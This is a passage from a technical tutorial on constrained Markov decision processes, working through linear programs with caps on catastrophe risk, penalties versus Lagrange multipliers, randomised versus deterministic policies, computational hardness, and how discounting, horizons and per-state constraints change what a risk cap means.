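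- **The process has to end.** Suppose an action keeps a robot in a parking bay forever. The flow equation for the bay then holds for any number of visits with that action, even if the robot never gets there, so the program could include reward from visits that never happen. Kushner and Kleinman show that this can't occur if every policy eventually ends the process. The planner can also treat the parking bay as a final state. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* drops the requirement that every policy must end the process, but assumes that every step has a positive cost. The charge for catastrophe is zero at almost every step, so this result does not cover it.
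- **Reward and risk may need different discounting.** Many planners discount reward, but the risk has to stay undiscounted, and a single set of visit counts cannot use two discount factors at once. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) deals with such problems in general. With a finite horizon there is a simpler solution, which the tiger example used: label each state with its time step, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) does, and multiply each year's reward by the right power of γ.
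- **The scale of x has to match the cap.** Kushwaha and colleagues discount the visits and multiply them by 1 − γ, so that they add up to 1. They then write the expected cost as Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), although this sum is now smaller than the expected cost by a factor of 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, a certain and immediate catastrophe would count as only 0.05. A planner who entered a cap of 0.05 without rescaling it would find that every policy satisfied it.

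### Solving an example by hand

The four policies A, B, C and D can come from a process with only three states: running, finished and catastrophe. At each step while the process is running, the planner chooses one of four actions, also labelled A to D. Each policy always chooses the action with its own letter.

| Action | Reward per step | Catastrophe | Finished | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
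| A | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| D | 4 | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The last three columns give the probabilities of the next state. Write x_A for the expected number of steps on which the planner takes action A, and likewise for the others. The process starts in the running state and stays there half the time, so the flow equation is

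x_A + x_D + x_B + x_C = 1 + 0.5 (x_A + x_D + x_B + x_C)

This means that the four numbers add up to 2, so the process runs for two steps on average. A planner who always takes action A earns 2 × 5 = 10 at a risk of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, and the other actions give the rewards and risks from the original table in the same way. The program is therefore to maximise

5x_A + 4x_D + 3.5x_B + x_C

subject to

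x_A + x_D + x_B + x_C = 2

0.10x_A + 0.075x_D + 0.025x_B + 0.02x_C ≤ τ

with none of the four numbers below zero.

When τ is 0.05, choosing x_B = 2 gives a reward of 7 and uses up the cap. To get a higher reward, the planner would have to replace some uses of B with A or D and offset the extra risk with C, the only action safer than B.

Replacing 0.1 uses of B with A adds 0.15 to the reward and 0.0075 to the risk. Replacing one use of B with C lowers the risk by 0.005, so the planner would have to replace 1.5 uses to offset the added risk, which would lower the reward by 3.75. If the planner used D instead of A, it would gain 0.05 in reward and lose 2.5 by offsetting the risk with C. Neither exchange is worthwhile, so x_B = 2 is the best solution. The policy formula gives π(B | running) = 2/2 = 1, so the planner always takes action B.

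### When no policy meets the cap

If τ is lowered to 0.03, no choice of x satisfies both constraints, and a solver reports that the program is infeasible. The smallest coefficient in the risk constraint is 0.02, and the four unknowns add up to 2, so the risk is at least 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 whatever the planner does.

For long-run average rewards, Kallenberg states as a theorem that the linear program is infeasible exactly when no policy satisfies the constraints. The same holds here because every policy corresponds to an occupancy measure. The result therefore covers randomised policies and policies that change over time, as well as the four in the table.

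A planner who uses a penalty never gets this answer. With M = 1,000, the calculation simply returns C.

A report of infeasibility does not show how far the cap is below the lowest achievable risk. To find that minimum, the planner can keep the flow equations, drop the cap and minimise Σ c(s, a) x(s, a). In the example the minimum is 0.04, which policy C achieves. Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm also starts by searching for the policy with the lowest risk, to check whether the cap can be met.

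The planner can then raise the cap to 0.04, look for a safer action that the model does not include, or decide not to run the process. Many models leave out this last option, so it is easy to overlook. If the planner may decline to start, for a reward of 1 and no risk (like policy E in the previous section), the program is feasible for any cap. The tiger manager can't decline, since doing nothing is more dangerous. If a conservation agency demanded a ten-year extinction risk of at most 10%, the program would be infeasible because the lowest achievable risk is about 45%, and better management of the same kind would be unlikely to meet that limit.

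A problem that is infeasible in the model may be feasible in reality, because the model may be wrong. If the figure of 0.04 for C came from four catastrophes in 100 simulated runs, a true risk of 0.03 would be quite plausible. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that some policy meets the constraints, as is common in work on learning algorithms. This assumption makes proofs easier, but in practice the planner has to check it.

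### The curve of reward against cap

Solving the program for a range of caps shows how much reward each level of risk makes possible:

| Cap τ | Highest expected reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.04 | no feasible policy |
| 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 9 |
| 0.20 or more | 10 |

On a graph with the cap on the horizontal axis, the curve begins at (0.04; 2). It rises in a steep straight line to (0.05; 7), then in a much flatter one to (0.20; 10). From there it is horizontal, because the cap now allows A, which has the highest reward. The points between the corners belong to randomised policies, which the next section explains. D is not on the curve because it earns 8 at a risk of 0.15, while a combination of A and B earns 9 at the same risk.

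In every problem of this kind, the curve never falls as the cap rises, because every policy allowed under a lower cap is still allowed. It also never gets steeper. If two occupancy measures satisfy the flow equations, so does their average, and its risk and reward are halfway between theirs. Between any two of its points, the curve therefore lies on or above the straight line joining them.

Piunovskiy and Zhang prove in *Extreme Occupation Measures in Markov Decision Processes with an Absorbing State* that if a finite occupancy measure is a corner, meaning that it is not a mixture of others, then some deterministic policy that doesn't change over time produces it.

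A decision-maker who has no particular cap in mind can use the curve to choose one. Moving from 0.04 to 0.05 adds 5 units of reward for one percentage point of risk. After that, each further percentage point adds only 0.2 units. Someone who would accept an extra percentage point of risk for 5 units but not for 0.2 should set the cap at 0.05. Someone who would accept it even for 0.2 should go to 0.20, and someone who would refuse it even for 5 should stay at 0.04. These questions are easier to answer than how large M should be, because they concern choices that the planner actually has. (The slope of the curve is also the penalty that would lead to the same trade-off, as the next section explains.)

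The curve can also show that a cap is badly placed. A committee might choose 4% because it sounds stricter than 5%, without knowing that lowering the cap from 5% to 4% loses 5 of the 7 units that B would earn. If a regulator has already set the cap at 5%, the operator can see that complying earns 3 units less than A.

The danger in choosing the cap this way is that higher rewards can loosen it. If a new market doubled all the rewards, the flat part of the curve would rise by 0.4 units per percentage point instead of 0.2, and a decision-maker who accepts an extra percentage point of risk for 0.3 units would move the cap from 0.05 to 0.20. That is reasonable for someone willing to trade risk against reward. Someone who thinks a 20% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable at any profit should set τ before looking at the rewards, and use the curve only to find out whether the cap is feasible and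 how much reward it gives up.

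## Tuned penalties, randomised policies and deterministic policies

In the example with four policies, any penalty M between 20 and 500 makes B the best policy, and B is also the best policy under a cap of 0.05. A supporter of penalties could therefore object that M does not have to be enormous, and that the cap looks unnecessary if a moderate penalty gives the same answer.

For a cap of 0.05 the objection is correct. For a cap of 0.10 it fails, because no penalty singles out the best policy.

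### The multiplier

The **Lagrangian** combines the reward, the risk and the cap in one expression:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(ξ(π) − τ)

Here λ is a penalty per unit of risk, like M, but it applies to the difference between the policy's risk and the cap τ. A policy loses points if its risk is above τ and gains points if its risk is below it. L equals the penalised score with M = λ, plus λτ. Since λτ is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest L also has the highest penalised score.

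If a policy meets the cap, ξ(π) − τ is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as V. Whatever λ is, the highest L of any policy is therefore an upper limit on the reward that the planner can earn under the cap. For τ = 0.10, the limits are:

| λ | Best policy under the penalty | Penalised score | Upper limit (score + 0.10λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | A | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | A and B tie | 6 | 8 |
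| 100 | B | 2 | 12 |
| 500 | B and C tie | −18 | 32 |

The lowest limit is 8, at λ = 20, and 8 is also the highest reward under this cap. **Strong duality** means these two numbers are equal. It holds for every constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions if some policy meets the cap and the planner may randomise. The λ that gives the lowest limit is the **multiplier**.

The curve of reward against cap shows why. For a fixed λ, the upper limit is a straight line with slope λ that never passes below the curve. Since the curve never gets steeper as the cap rises, every point on it touches at least one of these lines. The line for λ = 20 is 6 + 20τ, which matches the flatter part of the curve, from a cap of 0.05 to 0.20. The line for λ = 500 is −18 + 500τ, which matches the steeper part, from 0.04 to 0.05. The multiplier is therefore the slope of the curve, or the reward gained per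 unit of extra risk.

A line with any slope from 20 to 500 touches the curve at the corner between the two parts, where τ is 0.05. For a penalty strictly between these values, B alone has the highest score, so the penalty and the cap lead to the same choice.

Even then, the planner has to find the right penalty by solving the penalised problem for several values of M and comparing each solution's risk with the cap. The policy that a given penalty selects also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards doubled, a planner with M = 30 would switch from B to A, while a planner with a fixed cap of 0.05 would still choose B.

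### When the right penalty leaves a tie

Under a cap of 0.10, the best policy takes action A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 whenever the process is running. Its reward and risk are

10 × 1/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 8

0.20 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.10

The multiplier is 20, but with M = 20, A and B both score 6, as does every mixture of the two. Even a planner who knows the exact multiplier can't use the scores to choose between A, which has twice the permitted risk, and B, which earns 1 unit less than the cap allows. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the best policy is A at M = 19.9 and B at M = 20.1.

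The multiplier is also 20 for every other cap between 0.05 and 0.20, so the penalised problem is the same for all of them. But the planner should play A one time in fifteen when τ = 0.06 and fourteen times in fifteen when τ = 0.19.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on whether a single reward can express every goal, compares the tie to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy wins nothing on average, so any strategy is a best response. But only a player who also picks each option a third of the time is safe if the opponent adapts. In the capped problem, the opponent would set λ to make L as low as possible. If the planner plays A, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ, and if the planner plays B, the opponent can lower L to 7 by setting λ to 0. With the one-third mixture, the risk equals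 the cap, so L is 8 for any λ.

Massiani and colleagues give a simpler example. A system starts in a safe state, where the controller can either stay and earn nothing or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor γ is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. If the controller takes the unsafe action with probability θ, its discounted reward and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ, so the best controller within the limit has θ = 0.1.

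The penalty p falls one step after the failure and is therefore discounted once more. The penalised score is

0.1θ × (1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the best controller always fails, and if p is above 10, it never does. At p = 10 the score is 0 for every θ, so every controller is optimal, from one that never takes the unsafe action to one that always does. Strong duality holds at this penalty, yet most of the controllers that it allows either break the limit or earn less than they could. (The formula counts a single choice. If the controller chose again at every step, the limit would allow a θ of about 0.09, and the tie at p = 10 would remain.)

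Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks in which some risk is allowed. The word "alone" matters, because a planner can repair the penalty method. At M = 20 the planner finds the two tied policies, measures their risks and mixes them so that the average risk equals the cap. The probability of A is then

(τ − ξ_B) / (ξ_A − ξ_B) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 1/3

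This gives the best policy under the cap, but the planner has had to use the cap to find it. (Many learning algorithms adjust λ as they run, which a later section discusses.)

A cap of zero avoids the tie. As Massiani and colleagues explain, such a cap applies to every possible run, so the planner can delete any action that might lead out of the viability kernel and solve an ordinary MDP with the remaining actions. That MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. With a cap of 5%, the planner can't delete actions this way, because an action that is too risky to take every time may be acceptable some of the time.

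### Why the best policy may randomise

The four deterministic policies have only four levels of risk. A cap of 0.10 falls between two of them, so a planner using a deterministic policy leaves part of the permitted risk unused. Randomising lets the planner use exactly the permitted amount.

The tiger manager with a two-year horizon and a cap of 16% has the same problem, because protecting the tigers only in year 1 gives a risk of 15.2%. If the manager protects them in year 1 with probability about 0.80, the risk is exactly 16% and the reward rises from about 313 to about 315.

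Randomisation can be confined to very few states. A linear program that has a solution also has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints (not counting the requirement that no unknown is negative). With 100 states and one cap there are 101 constraints, so at most 101 of the visit counts x(s, a) are positive. If the process visits every state, each state needs at least one positive count, so at most one state has two actions and the policy is deterministic everywhere else.

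*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proved a similar result for problems with infinitely many states. With c constraints, some optimal policy uses at most c more actions than a deterministic policy, so it randomises in at most c states. This assumes that reward and costs have the same discount factor. If the discount factors differ, *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* shows that the best policy may have to change over time. It randomises only during some initial period, with at most c extra actions in total, and then follows a fixed deterministic rule.

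The correct probabilities also depend on where the process starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with two states, left and right, and a discount factor of 0, so only the first step counts. On the left, the planner can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 but uses 1 unit of a budget. Starting on the right earns 1 and adds 1 unit to the budget. The budget must not be negative on average.

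If three quarters of runs start on the left, the other quarter add 0.25 units on average, so the planner can move right in a third of the runs that start on the left. If nine tenths start on the left, the planner can move right in only one ninth of those runs. If half or fewer start on the left, it can always move right. The best rule for the left state therefore depends on how often runs start there.

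In this example, ruling out randomisation can greatly reduce the reward. When 51% of runs start on the left, moving in 96% of them earns about 0.98. Always moving would slightly exceed the budget, so the best deterministic policy is never to move, which earns 0.49, the lowest reward of any policy.

### Objections to deciding by lot

A randomised policy could require conservation managers to draw lots to decide whether to protect tigers this year, and few would want to explain that. Taleghan and Dietterich look only for deterministic policies because, they report, the stakeholders in their work on invasive species find randomised behaviour "confusing and undesirable". They also cite a warning by Eugene Feinberg, who studies constrained MDPs, that randomisation could make the total reward more variable.

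Engineers have similar concerns. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are predictable and easier to implement. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that if a website shows each customer something chosen at random, its owner may have trouble reproducing or justifying what a customer saw. Storing the random numbers makes the choice reproducible, but the owner still has to explain why the site treated two identical customers differently.

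Another objection is specific to risk. The one-third mixture has a risk of 10% before any draw. If the first draw is A, the risk of the whole run rises to 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 15%, and if it is B, the risk falls to 7.5%. Someone who learns that the draw was A may reasonably complain that the planner is about to exceed the cap.

The planner can respond to these objections in several ways:

- **Choose a different cap.** The best policies at 0.05 and 0.20 are deterministic. A committee that picked 0.10 because it is a round number may be happy to move to one of these.
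- **Accept a lower reward.** Under a cap of 0.10, always playing B costs 1 unit out of 8. For the tiger manager, protecting the tigers every time in year 1 costs less than 1% of the reward and lowers the risk.
- **Spread the actions over many cases.** An agency with 30 similar tiger populations could protect 24 of them in year 1 under a published rule. The average risk would be just under 16%, but the six unprotected populations would each have a risk of 19%, so this works only if the cap applies to the average.
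- **Use a fixed schedule.** In the three-state process, a planner can play B on the first step, A on the second, B on the third, and so on. The process reaches each further step half as often as the one before, so the expected number of steps with action A is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which adds up to 2/3. This is the same as under the one-third mixture, so the reward is again 8 and the risk 0.10, without any draw.

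A fixed schedule can replace a random draw only if the same decision recurs. The tiger manager decides about year 1 only once, so no schedule can replace the draw.

### Policies that no penalty selects

Many planners want a deterministic, **stationary** rule, whose action depends only on the present state and not on the time or earlier events. In the three-state process, the only such rules are A, B, C and D. The table compares the rewards available under different caps.

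| Cap τ | Best of all policies | Best of A, B, C and D | Best of the four that some penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 4.5 | 2 (C) | 2 (C) |
| 0.05 | 7 | 7 (B) | 7 (B) |
| 0.10 | 8 | 7 (B) | 7 (B) |
| 0.15 | 9 | 8 (D) | 7 (B) |
| 0.19 | 9.8 | 8 (D) | 7 (B) |
| 0.20 | 10 | 10 (A) | 10 (A) |

At a cap of 0.15, the best of the four is D, which uses up the cap and earns 8. But no penalty leads to D. Its score exceeds A's when

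8 − 0.15M > 10 − 0.20M

which requires M to be above 40. It exceeds B's when

8 − 0.15M > 7 − 0.05M

which requires M to be below 10. No number satisfies both, so a planner who tries every possible penalty and keeps the best stationary deterministic policy within the cap ends up with B and loses 1 unit of reward.

D lies below the curve of reward against cap, but that doesn't matter to a planner who can't use mixtures. Strong duality fails without mixtures, because the lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian is still 9, at λ = 20, while the best remaining policy earns only 8.

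This does not depend on unusual numbers. Suppose every run passes through exactly one of three places, and the planner can take a risky shortcut at each. The figures below already account for how often a run reaches each place.

| Shortcut | Added reward | Added risk (percentage points) | Reward per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |

If the cap allows 7 percentage points of risk, the best deterministic policy uses shortcuts 2 and 3, for a reward of 17. A penalty can't produce this combination. Any penalty that makes shortcut 3 worthwhile also makes shortcut 1 worthwhile, because shortcut 1 brings more reward for each point of risk. The best policy that a penalty can produce within the cap uses shortcuts 1 and 2, for a reward of 16. The best randomised policy uses these two every time and shortcut 3 in a third of the runs that reach it, for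 a reward of about 18.3.

Taleghan and Dietterich's algorithm has this limitation. It maximises w times the reward minus (1 − w) times the risk, and searches for a suitable weight w between 0 and 1. The search is efficient because raising w never lowers the reward or the risk of the chosen policy. The paper's abstract says the goal is to come close to the best stationary deterministic policy, but the formal guarantee compares the result only with policies that some w selects. With a cap of 0.15, the benchmark would therefore be B rather than D.

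They also test only evenly spaced values of w, which can make a planner miss B. B is the best policy for w between about 0.002 and 0.048, so a search in steps of 0.05 would go straight from C at w = 0 to A at w = 0.05.

### How hard it is to find the best deterministic policy

Minimising the risk shows whether any deterministic policy meets a single cap, but finding the best deterministic policy that meets it is much harder. Choosing among the three shortcuts is a small case of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Here, risk takes the place of weight. The problem is easy if items can be divided, as randomising allows, and hard if each item must be packed whole.

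Feinberg (2000) proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding an optimal deterministic policy for a constrained discounted MDP is NP-hard. A method that always solved this problem in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found such a method. The proof uses one of them, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a traveller can visit every city on a map exactly once and return home.

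*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a version of the argument. The cities are the states and the roads are the actions, so a deterministic policy chooses one road out of each city. The traveller earns 1 on every departure from home, and γ is 1/2. A traveller who returns home every m steps earns a total of 1/(1 − 1/2ᵐ). With three cities, a full tour earns 8/7, a trip to one neighbour and back earns 4/3, and never returning earns 1. Two constraints, that the value be at least 8/7 and at most 8/7, therefore leave only full tours. A quick way to find out whether any deterministic policy meets both constraints would also solve the traveller's problem quickly. The argument doesn't apply to randomised policies, because they can reach an average of 8/7 without a full tour.

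Feinberg's hardness result for stationary deterministic policies doesn't need unequal discount factors, and the version with cities uses a single one. Taleghan and Dietterich, who cite Feinberg's paper among others, write that finding such policies is NP-complete if reward and risk have unequal discount factors. Feinberg also showed that with several discount factors, finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard even if the policy may randomise.

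*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs (2021)* covers the related problem of finding a stationary deterministic policy that maximises the probability of reaching a target while keeping the total discounted cost below a threshold. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-complete.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and planners can still solve many problems of moderate size. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turned the search into a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each action in each state has a variable that is 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if not, and only one action per state may be allowed. Their method finds stationary deterministic policies for problems with one or several discount factors. In the example with a cap of 0.15, an exact solver of this kind would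 find D. However, the solving time can grow exponentially with problem size.

McMahan developed two approximation methods for larger problems. Both assume a finite horizon in their main form and allow a deterministic policy to depend on what has happened so far. The 2024 method handles one constraint on an expected cost, such as a cap on risk. It finds a policy that stays within the cap and whose reward is as close as desired to the highest that any deterministic policy can achieve under that cap. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

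In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) extended this to several constraints and to limits on the probability that a total cost exceeds a threshold. For any chosen ε, the method either finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best deterministic policy that meets the limits, while exceeding each limit by at most ε, or correctly reports that no policy meets them. Some excess is unavoidable, because with two or more constraints even finding a deterministic policy that meets them is NP-hard. The number of constraints also has to stay fixed as the problem grows.

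The 2025 method adds a risk budget to the state. At each step, the planner chooses an action and divides the remaining budget among the possible next states. In the three-state process with a cap of 0.15, starting with action A uses 0.10 and leaves 0.05. Since the process continues only half the time, the planner can set a budget of 0.10 for the case where it does. Action B then uses 0.025 and leaves 0.075, which allows a budget of 0.15 on the next step, so the planner can play A again. Repeating this gives a fixed schedule of A, B, A, B and so on, which earns 9, the same as the best randomised policy and 1 more than D.

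Dividing a budget among many possible next states is again a knapsack problem. The method solves it approximately by rounding budgets up to multiples of a small unit, so the final policy can exceed the cap. A planner who can't accept any excess can run the method with a cap of τ − ε. The risk then stays within τ, but the reward is only guaranteed to match that of the best deterministic policy under the tighter cap.

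A polynomial running time can still be impractical. With one constraint, McMahan's bound for the 2025 method is proportional to H⁷S⁶A/ε³, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the allowed excess risk. For ten steps, 100 states, four actions and an excess risk of at most 0.001, this expression is about 4 × 10²⁸. Actual running times could be far below this worst-case bound. For the same problem, the linear program for the best randomised policy would have only about 4,000 unknowns.

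## Which probability the cap limits

So far, we have assumed that a catastrophe ends the process and that the cap applies to the undiscounted risk from the starting state. Many published methods change one of these assumptions. A cap of 0.05 may then allow a policy whose risk is far above 5%, or exclude one whose risk is far below it.

### Expected cost and probability

The expected total cost equals the probability of entering the catastrophic state if every run costs either 0 or 1, so the planner assigns a cost of 1 only once, on entry. If a run can incur that cost again, by staying in the state or by leaving and returning, the two quantities differ.

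Take a lake that can turn toxic and later recover, and charge 1 for each toxic year. Suppose two policies have these results over thirty years:

| Policy | Probability that the lake ever turns toxic | Toxic years if it does | Expected toxic years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, short | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Rare, long | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.15 on the expected number of toxic years allows the first policy and excludes the second. A cap of 5% on the probability that the lake ever turns toxic does the opposite. If N is the number of toxic years in a run, then

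E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1]

so the expected cost is the probability multiplied by the average number of toxic years in the runs that have any. Since that average is at least 1, the probability can't exceed the expected cost. This is a case of Markov's inequality:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

A planner who keeps E[N] at or below 0.05 therefore also keeps the probability at or below 5%. But this limit would exclude the second policy, whose risk is only 2%.

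A **chance constraint** limits the probability of an event directly. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, study the version that covers a whole run:

P(s_t is unsafe for some t ≤ T) ≤ τ

Assigning a cost to every unsafe step can reverse the order of two policies by risk. Suppose one policy becomes unsafe at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe, while the other becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, their expected costs are 0.3 and 0.2. If the policies are otherwise equal, a planner that multiplies this cost by a penalty picks the second policy, which is more likely to become unsafe, however large the penalty is.

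The remedy is to add a yes/no memory to the state. A variable b starts at 1, switches to 0 when the run first enters an unsafe state, and never switches back. The planner charges 1 only for the switch. Every run then costs 0 or 1, however often it re-enters, so the expected cost is the risk again:

E[1 − b_T] = ξ(π)

Adding this memory at most doubles the number of states, and the linear program for the capped problem still works. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area with at least 60% probability. The method with memory found a policy with an average cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for an earlier method that counted every unsafe step.

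The memory has a drawback when the process continues after the first violation. Once b is 0, further unsafe steps are not penalized, so the best policy stops avoiding them. In another test, the vehicle drove on through the restricted area once it had entered. In a fishery model, the planner had to keep the stock above 13 units for 100 steps with a probability of 75%. When the stock was likely to collapse anyway, the policy was to catch whatever was left. Penalizing every unsafe step only delayed this. The resulting policy protected the stock for most of the period and then fished it to collapse near the end.

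Schmid and colleagues consider such policies controversial for many applications. They think the whole-run constraint suits tasks that restart many times and whose constraint no longer matters after the first violation. A planner who cares about both whether the system enters the unsafe state and how long it stays there can use two constraints, one on the charge for the switch and one on the expected number of unsafe steps.

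### Discounted risk

Many algorithms discount costs as well as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy that leads to certain catastrophe at step 60 has a discounted risk of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so it meets a cap of 0.05.

Discounted risk is also a probability, but of a different event. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relates discounting to a horizon of random length. Suppose the process has a 5% chance of stopping at each step for some unrelated reason, so it runs for 20 steps on average. The discounted risk is then the probability that a catastrophe happens before the process stops.

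Discounting can be useful over unlimited time because it can distinguish between policies with the same undiscounted risk. The undiscounted risk for the tigers is 100% with or without management, while the discounted risk is about 52% with management and 66% without. But the discounted figures describe the tigers' real prospects only if the programme's chance of ending in each period matches the discount rate. A nuclear waste store, for example, doesn't have a 5% chance of closing each year just because its operator uses a 5% discount rate.

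Taleghan and Dietterich used a discount factor of 0.95 for both reward and risk when they compared algorithms. On a small grid with two catastrophic squares, they compared the policies that minimize discounted and undiscounted risk. The policy that minimizes discounted risk moved towards the goal more slowly. Delaying a catastrophe lowers the discounted risk even when the catastrophe is just as likely to happen eventually.

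Their printed definition of risk, which sums over all time steps, causes a further problem here. If the process stays in the catastrophic state forever, a catastrophe at step 50 counts as

0.077 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.077 × 20 ≈ 1.54

It counts as 0.077 only if the process stops on entry, so the same cap of 0.05 is twenty times stricter under the first reading.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how much discounting can weaken a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps from step 0 to step T. The worst case is a policy whose unsafe steps all come at the end. Its probability of an unsafe step can exceed the cap by a factor of

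(1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1) γᵀ (1 − γ))

For T = 50, this factor is about 4.7 when γ is 0.95, so a nominal cap of 5% could allow a risk of 24%. The factor falls to 1.3 at γ = 0.99 and to 1.03 at γ = 0.999. Dividing the cap by this factor restores the guarantee but excludes more policies whose risk was already acceptable.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) say in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a planner who wants to ensure safety can't discount the probability of failure at all. Over a finite horizon, labelling states by time step lets the planner discount reward without discounting that probability.

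### The horizon

Every cap on risk refers to some period, and the period can matter more than the cap. If a catastrophe has the same probability h every year, called the yearly hazard, the risk over n years is

ξₙ = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

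A cap of 5% over 1,000 years requires a yearly hazard of about 0.00005, or one in 19,500. An operator who can easily keep the hazard at 0.001 may have no way to achieve that. Schmid and colleagues note that the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions, so engineers who plan without an end date often limit the probability at each step instead:

P(s_t is unsafe) ≤ ε for every t

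This doesn't avoid the problem for permanent catastrophes. If the process never leaves a catastrophic state, the probability of being in one at step t is the probability of having entered one by then. The limit at the last step therefore caps the probability of catastrophe over the whole run. A planner who wants a yearly limit on a permanent catastrophe has to limit the hazard, which is the probability of entering a catastrophic state next year given that the process is still safe this year.

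Some systems can meet a lifetime cap. If the hazard starts at 0.001 per year and halves every ten years, the risk over unlimited time is only about 1.5%. A lifetime cap gives the planner a reason to make such lasting improvements, while a yearly cap gives no reason to lower the hazard further once it is below the limit.

With a short horizon, the planner can also postpone danger until after the period ends. A manager with a ten-year cap on the probability of extinction could let poachers take most of the tigers in year ten, as long as the last few were likely to survive until the year ended. Setting a new cap each decade does not keep the long-run risk low either, since ten successive risks of 5% compound to about 40% over a century.

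The horizon should therefore match how long people want the system to last, which may be much longer than the current manager's term. If the model isn't reliable that far ahead, the planner can use a shorter horizon and add a condition on the final state, such as a 95% probability that at least 100 tigers are alive in the final year.

### From the start or in every state

A cap on the risk from the starting state is an average over everything that might happen later. Suppose that a pump in a chemical plant fails in one run in 25. The operator can then shut the plant down, or keep producing until it explodes. If the risk in all other runs is 0.5%, the policy of carrying on has a total risk of

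0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.005 = 0.0448

This meets a cap of 0.05, although the policy takes no precautions after a pump failure. In general, if a run reaches a state with probability q, and runs that never reach it add ρ to the total risk, a cap of τ allows a risk of up to (τ − ρ)/q from that state.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, derive a similar rule for long-run averages and warn that the constraint may become unreasonably loose in unlikely states. It can also become stricter, as in an example they take from Moshe Haviv, where a system may be in bad states at most 12.5% of the time. Half of all runs enter a region where the system is in bad states 20% of the time, whatever the planner does. In the other half, the planner chooses between a region that gives a reward of 10 per step and one that gives 20 but where the system is in bad states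 10% of the time.

A planner who started at this choice would take the 20, since its 10% risk is within the limit, but a planner who starts earlier can't, because the average risk would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit. What happens in runs that went the other way therefore restricts the choice in this one. Chong and his co-authors accept this as a legitimate concern.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to go through one of two tunnels, with a limit of 5 on expected damage. The first tunnel offers more reward but has a 50% chance of rocks, which would cause damage of 10. The second has no rocks. A sensor that is right 80% of the time then reports rocks in the first tunnel, which raises the expected damage there to 8. The best policy under the limit still takes the first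 tunnel, because the expected damage would have been 2 if the sensor had reported no rocks, and the average of 8 and 2 is 5. The paper calls this "stochastic self-destruction".

In a simplified version with explicit rewards, the best plan earns 12. If the rover replans after the bad reading under the same limit of 5, it switches to a different plan and earns less than the 10 it could have earned by choosing differently at the start.

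The original plan can be defended. Whoever set the limit accepted an average across runs, and the planner collects the most reward by taking risks where they add the most to it. But once a pump has failed, the safety of other runs does not help the people in the plant.

Ho and colleagues respond with **recursive constraints**, which apply to every history that the policy can produce:

cost so far + expected cost still to come ≤ limit

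Good readings can no longer make up for bad ones. The planner also no longer needs to randomise, because every action it might draw has to meet the limit by itself. So if any policy meets the constraints, some deterministic policy is optimal.

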